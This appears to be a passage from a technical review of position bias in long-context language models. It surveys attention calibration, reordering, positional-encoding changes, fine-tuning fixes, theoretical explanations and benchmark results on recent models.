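Attention sorting beat calibration in five of the eight settings. Adding calibration to the LongLLMLingua order helped in all eight, although Tulu's gains on SynthWiki amount to three or four questions out of 990. The 2024 paper describes this combination as consistently the best method, but in its own results attention sorting did better for Vicuna on NaturalQuestions with 20 documents, and calibration alone did better for Tulu on NaturalQuestions with both 10 and 20 documents.

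Reordering can also make a model perform worse. With 20 documents from NaturalQuestions, Tulu scored 10 points lower when the gold document was last than when it was first. Attention sorting moves the best document to the end, and it left Tulu slightly worse off than no correction. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026) avoid this by first measuring which positions a given model attends to most, then putting the best documents there. They report improvements on ten models.

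Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that calibration takes much more computation, because it needs an extra pass through the model for each position, or 20 more passes for 20 documents. They also warned that the additive formula may be too simple and that some tasks may benefit from the bias. They had not found the cause of the bias, which could lie in the training text, the model's design or the training process. Users of a commercial model generally can't apply calibration, because they can't read or change the model's attention weights.

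### Cheaper estimates of the bias

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, replace the question instead of the documents. They record the attention each document receives from the real question, then repeat the measurement with "N/A" as the question and subtract the second result from the first. Two passes are enough for any number of documents, and the second adds only about 30% to the running time. The subtraction also corrects for punctuation and other tokens that attract attention whatever the question is, which a dummy document can't do. However, the method only ranks documents and does not change the model's attention while it answers.

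Considerable bias remains after the subtraction. In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the documents and measured the correlation between the resulting scores, where 1 means that order has no effect. For Llama 3.1 on a set of scientific claims, the subtraction raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.43. Results for two other models and a second dataset were similar.

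Karypis and colleagues also found that the subtraction can make rankings worse. Ranking prompts often include instructions, such as a long description of the user, which stay in the prompt when "N/A" replaces the question. The model then attends to documents that suit the description, and the subtraction removes that useful signal. On one such task, Llama's ranking score, out of 1, fell from 0.68 without calibration to 0.23 with it, then rose to 0.81 when they removed the instructions from the "N/A" pass. But on another task, removing a short instruction shared by all the questions cut Qwen3's score from 0.81 to 0.29, so no single baseline is right for every prompt.

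Estimating the bias from the original prompt takes even less computation. Peysakhovich and Lerer had suggested in a footnote that correcting for each position's bias might make repeated sorting unnecessary, though they doubted that one estimate would suit different tasks or even different questions. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*. Since nearly all the documents in a long prompt are distractors, the attention they receive shows how the bias varies by position. The program sets aside the few documents with the most attention, fits a curve to the scores of the rest, uses that curve to correct every score, and sorts once.

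The paper discloses that an automated research system came up with the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text, while the human authors reviewed it and confirmed that the results came from code that had actually run. The test used SynthWiki prompts of about 28,000 tokens.

| Model | No sorting | One sort | One corrected sort | Five sorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
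| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

LLaMA had no room to improve, because one ordinary sort already moved the gold document almost to the end. YaRN, which is strongly biased towards the end of the prompt, gained 8.7 points but stayed 15 points below the result of five sorts. The test favoured the correction, because Tang and colleagues tuned its settings on the same questions they used to report results. The test raises doubts about the additive formula, although it doesn't directly test the 2024 method, which uses a dummy document and changes the attention itself. If a document's relevance added the same amount of attention in every position, one good correction should reveal that relevance. Repeated sorting might work better because the relevance signal is weaker far from the question, but the experiment didn't measure this.

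### Changes to the model's position information

Other researchers have intervened earlier in the computation, before the model calculates attention weights. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token and passes from layer to layer. Models receive explicit information about word order, but they can also pick it up indirectly, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the number of those grows with position.

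They tested whether this indirect information matters by giving Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asking for one value. In layers 2 to 8, they blocked the relevant entry from attending to anything before it, as if it came first. Attention to that entry then rose in layers 15 to 20, which they had not changed, so the hidden states must have carried the information forward. They then found individual numbers in the hidden states that rise or fall steadily with position. Their correction shrinks or reverses one of these numbers when the model computes attention from the last token.

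With 20 documents from NaturalQuestions, this lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 70.4% to 63.8% when the gold document was first, but raised it from 46.8% to 53.6% when the document was tenth and from 47.8% to 55.6% when it was last. Calibrated attention had also lowered accuracy at the start and raised it in the middle by similar amounts. The method of Yu and colleagues adds very little running time, but it requires searching for the right number in each model. It can also reduce accuracy, as it did on a longer key-value test, where LLaMA-2-13B's average fell from 71.0% to 53.9%.

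Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, changed the model's explicit information about word order. Most current models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, some quickly and some slowly. Over a long distance, the fast pairs rotate many times and no longer give a consistent signal. Zhang and colleagues argue that attention calibration comes too late because distance has already weakened the signal it rescales. Their method makes one pass to find which sentences the question attends to. For a second pass, it shrinks the encoded distances across irrelevant text in the fast pairs. This brings the relevant sentences closer to the question in the encoding without moving or deleting any text.

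Average accuracy over five tasks rose by 2.4 to 8.9 points on four models. Ms-PoE, a method from another of the 2024 papers called "Found in the Middle", rescales positions the same way for every question. In the same tests, it did worse on average than the unmodified model. The comparison did not include calibrated attention, so the claim that calibrated attention acts too late has not been tested directly.

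### Training on shuffled documents

All these methods work without retraining the model. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, retrained Vicuna slightly, using 2,287 questions and less than an hour on one graphics processor. Each training prompt had the gold document in a random place among 19 shuffled distractors, and the target was the answer Vicuna gave when it saw the gold document alone. They compared this with training on the correct answers, using distractors that were either shuffled or in a search engine's order, and with training that explicitly rewards attention to the gold document. A larger model judged the answers, so the percentages are not comparable with those from 2024.

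| Version of Vicuna | Gold first | Gold in middle | Gold last | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| Correct answers, search order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 53.3 |
| Correct answers, shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 62.2 |
| Own answers, shuffled | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| Rewarded attention | 46.7 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 46.7 |

Search engines put the most plausible distractors first, so a model trained on documents in that order learns to rely less on early ones. Shuffling the documents prevents this. In the two rows for correct answers, which use the same targets, shuffling raised the worst-position score by 9 points. Training on the model's own answers instead changed its behaviour on other tasks less, and on the newer Qwen2.5-7B it raised accuracy in every position.

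The last row is hard to explain by attention alone. Rewarding attention increased the gold document's share of attention three times as much as training on Vicuna's own answers did, but accuracy was no better on average and much worse when the gold document came first. Ma and colleagues also retrained only parts of the model. Changing the parts that set the attention weights lost accuracy, while changing only the parts that determine what information is passed on once a token receives attention worked as well as the full method. The 2024 results still show that redirecting attention can help an unmodified model, but how well a model uses a document also depends on what information it extracts.

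## Theory and behavioural tests of position bias

The 2024 paper left open whether the U-shaped curve in attention comes from the model's design, the text it learns from or the training process. Several groups have since studied that question, mostly by measuring how strongly each position in a prompt influences the output. Others have tested only the model's behaviour, checking whether its answers change when information moves to a different place in the prompt.

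### Routes through a causal mask

Most LLMs have a causal mask, which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this mask favours the start of a prompt and that the effect grows with the number of layers.

A three-token prompt shows why. Suppose that every token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the third token holds an equal mix of all three, and the second holds an equal mix of the first two. In the second layer, the third token attends to these mixtures, so information from the first token can reach it by three routes: directly from the first position, through the second, or through what the third token had already absorbed. Information from the second token has two routes, and the third token's own content has one. The top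 row of the table gives the resulting shares.

| Third token's content after two layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Half attention, half residual connection | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Each additional layer increases the first token's share, which approaches 100% in a very deep network. This produces a bias towards the start rather than a U-shaped bias.

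Real models also have residual connections, which carry a token's previous state forward and add the layer's output to it. The bottom row gives the previous state half the weight. The last token now keeps much of its own content, and the middle token has the smallest share.

Positional encoding, the information a model receives about word order, can also pull towards the end. Some encodings weaken attention steadily with distance. For one of these, Wu and colleagues showed that a token's influence from x tokens back, at depth t, is roughly proportional to

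```
C(t + x, x) × exp(-m × x)
```

The first factor counts the routes and grows with distance. The second is the decay, with strength m. Their product peaks at x = t / (exp(m) - 1). For a depth of t = 24 and a decay of about 10% per token (m = 0.1), the peak is about 228 tokens back. Doubling the depth doubles that distance. The curve has one peak and no dip, so the mask and this encoding do not produce a U-shaped curve by themselves.

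In Wu and colleagues' experiments, small networks learned to recall the label of one item among eight. The networks showed a U-shaped bias towards the first and last positions only when they had positional encoding and the training data always put the answer first or last. When the answers were spread evenly across positions, the networks were biased towards the start.

### Influence before and after training

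Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the general version of the table's bottom row and compared it with a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random, untrained weights. Chowdhury measured how much a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens altered the model's final internal state. Influence was high at the start, low in the middle and very high at the last token. Removing the positional encoding made almost no difference.

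This rules out training as the only source of a U-shaped influence curve. However, the right arm of the untrained curve covers only one token. In a question-answering prompt, that token usually belongs to the question, and the final document may end dozens of tokens earlier. Chowdhury found that training spreads the advantage over the last 10 to 15% of the prompt, so the untrained architecture can't by itself explain why a model would favour a whole document near the end.

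Chowdhury also suggests that training contributes to the bias. The signal that adjusts a model's weights travels back along the same routes, so it reaches middle positions weakly and the model learns to use them slowly. In the fully trained Qwen2, the strongest influence was about 1,000 times the weakest, up from about 100 times before training. A separate run of 100 training steps didn't increase the influence of middle positions either, though that is far too short to show what full training can do. Chowdhury does not claim that any of these measurements represents retrieval accuracy.

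In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured the balance between attention and residual connection in every layer of ten trained models. They used this balance to predict each model's influence curve, then compared the prediction with the measured curve. The average error over 30 combinations of model and text was 0.09, on a scale where 0 means identical curves and 1 means that all the influence is at the wrong end. The error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mix of attention and residual connection. When they changed the strength of attention inside six models, the bias shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

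Chowdhury objects that a theory based on values measured in trained models cannot separate the effects of design from those of training. The objection is fair about where position bias comes from, but the measured balance describes trained models much better than a fixed one does. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and wrong answers to later work.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found that recent words matter more and early words less in deeper layers. They tested four older models on windows of ten words. Their finding is compatible with Wu and colleagues', though the two seem to conflict, because the two groups measured different things. Rahimi and colleagues measured how much the state at each position in each layer contributed to the next word, while Wu and colleagues traced where the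 information originally came from. A model predicts the next word from the last position, so by the final layer only the state there can contribute, and that state may already contain information from early words. Rahimi and colleagues also scrambled the words and got almost the same curves, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on content.

### Retrieval demands during training

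Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, tested whether position bias comes from what training requires of a model. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from random weights on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven items. Models trained on the whole-list task began their recall at the start of the list, while those trained on the last-items task did best near the end. When GPT-2 had to learn both tasks, its accuracy was U-shaped, higher at the two ends of the list than in the middle.

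The advantage at the end is unsurprising, because the combined task requires the last items twice. The advantage at the start is harder to explain, since repeating a whole list gives every item equal importance. It depended on the model's design. T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to the entire list, was about equally likely to begin anywhere, while an older kind of network that reads strictly from left to right favoured the start. Disrupting the layers in which the first token attracted most of the attention removed GPT-2's advantage at the start and worsened its recall of the whole list.

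This account therefore depends on the architecture too. Its weak point is extending the results from word lists to real training text, because Salvatore and colleagues didn't measure how often books, web pages or code require recent rather than distant information. Their Llama model is also the best evidence against a purely architectural explanation, because it has a causal mask and residual connections yet recalled nearly every item at every position, even after learning both tasks.

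Further training can also reduce an existing bias. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked the Hunyuan-A13B model during additional training on long texts. In prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first assigned the correct answer an especially low probability when the relevant passage was 30 to 80% of the way through. This effect weakened substantially as training continued. The most likely answer to the 2024 question is that the architecture gives more influence to text near the beginning and end of a prompt, and training determines how much this affects the model's answers.

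### Newer models with random distractors

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test on eight newer models. They put the gold document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions for five of the models when they answered without extended reasoning.

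| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500. Even an unbiased model would show some gap, because the measure compares the highest and lowest of five scores. Size clearly helps among the smaller models, but in English the models above 8 billion parameters are hard to tell apart.

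These gaps are far smaller than the 22 points that GPT-3.5-Turbo lost in 2023, but the different models are only part of the reason. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, so most were unrelated to the question, unlike those in the 2023 test.

Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and accuracy varied less across positions. They describe such models as nearly immune to position bias, but this claim is broad given that they tested only two models from one developer and used an easy set of distractors.

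In their multiple-choice tests, they moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured the same kind of gap. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Demonstrations, which the 2023 paper criticised, can evidently introduce a position bias of their own. Asking Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step, with no examples, cut its gap to 5.1 points. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, so a good English result may not carry over to other languages.

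### A question hidden among similar questions

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the question instead of the document that answers it. They put a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt and filled the rest with other maths problems, which had worked solutions in one version and none in the other. The table shows how many percentage points four newer models gained or lost when the target problem moved from the end to the middle.

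| Model | Solved, 8,000 tokens | Solved, 64,000 | Unanswered, 8,000 | Unanswered, 32,000 | Unanswered, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −4 | −32 | −16 | −18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | −36 | −40 | −50 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | +2 | −20 | −38 | −34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −32 | −56 | −44 | −54 |

Each score is based on 50 problems, so one problem counts for two points and the margin of error on a single score can reach 14 points. Differences of 2 or 4 points could easily be chance, but the losses of 30 or more are too large to be chance. Extended reasoning did not eliminate these losses. It was on for every model here except GLM-5.1, whose results did not stand out.

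The difference between solved and unanswered filler makes it unclear what the test measures. When the filler problems are solved, the target is the only one without a solution, so a model can identify it in any position. When they are unanswered, a target in the middle looks like the others, while one at the end is the natural one to answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the target as embedded in the filler and don't mention a label or instruction that singles it out. They concede that what they call positional sensitivity may partly be interference from the other questions.

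Two of their checks fit that interpretation. Adding a second copy of the target at the end of an 8,000-token prompt brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal end-of-prompt score. Putting both copies in the middle, which made the target the only repeated question, raised the older Kimi K2.5's score from 40% to 92%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose only from 68% to 72%, so ambiguity may not be the full explanation.

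Some of the failures are harder to attribute to uncertainty about which question to answer. At 8,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4% when the target was in the middle of solved problems and 90% when it was at the end. Its wrong answers for the middle position matched the last worked solution in the prompt. Its score also fell by about 30 points at 64,000 tokens when the filler was unrelated prose, which made the target question clear. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score fell by 32 points among solved problems, where the target should also have been identifiable.

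With unrelated prose, three of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested stayed within 4 points at every length. That agrees with Li and colleagues' small gaps and suggests that the surrounding text accounts for much of the disagreement. Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, had already varied the distractors while keeping the models and questions the same. Llama 2, Solar and Mixtral showed no significant position bias among random documents, but all three did among search results that lacked the answer. With five documents, moving the one containing the answer from first to last lowered Llama 2's score by 12.5% among search results and by 1.2% among random documents.

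The direction of the bias also varied. Mixtral did better when the gold document was last, and on one dataset Llama 2 did best when it was in the middle. A correction designed for a U-shaped bias would make performance worse in such cases.

### Position bias in realistic retrieval

All these tests control where the useful text goes, but real search results may contain several useful passages or none. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations on questions from three datasets, using three Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B.

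Qwen's accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on where the one relevant passage appeared among four weak distractors. Cuconasu and colleagues defined a hard distractor as a passage that contains no answer but, when shown alone, leads the model to attempt one more than 80% of the time. Hard distractors misled the model more at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle.

They then tested several orderings of the top five passages from real searches. Qwen scored 68.5% with the passages in search order, 71.0% with them shuffled, and 71.7% with the highest-ranked passages in the positions it used best. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% in every order. No order differed significantly from shuffling.

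Their explanation is that search systems rank the most misleading passages near the top, along with the most relevant ones. With the stronger search systems, more than 60% of queries had at least one hard distractor in the first ten results. Moving the top results to positions the model favours therefore gives both kinds of passage more influence, and the effects roughly cancel. Better search or better resistance to misleading text would improve accuracy more than reordering.

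This is a strong argument against elaborate sorting for lists of only five passages, but we can infer less from it about reliability because it compares average scores. If changing the order turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the average stays the same, but twenty users get a different result only because the passages were reordered.

### Position tests in developers' reports

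Developers could settle some of this by publishing position-controlled results for their own models, but Zhang and colleagues found few in May 2026 when they checked the official reports for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They looked for results from seven families of long-context tests for each model, and none of the 28 possible results appeared in a main results table. Four appeared elsewhere, for a base model or a small stand-in used to justify a design choice. The main tables did contain 20 of 28 possible results on coding and agent tasks. Such tasks often involve long prompts, but readers can't tell from the scores whether a model failed because the task was hard or because the information it needed was in the wrong place.
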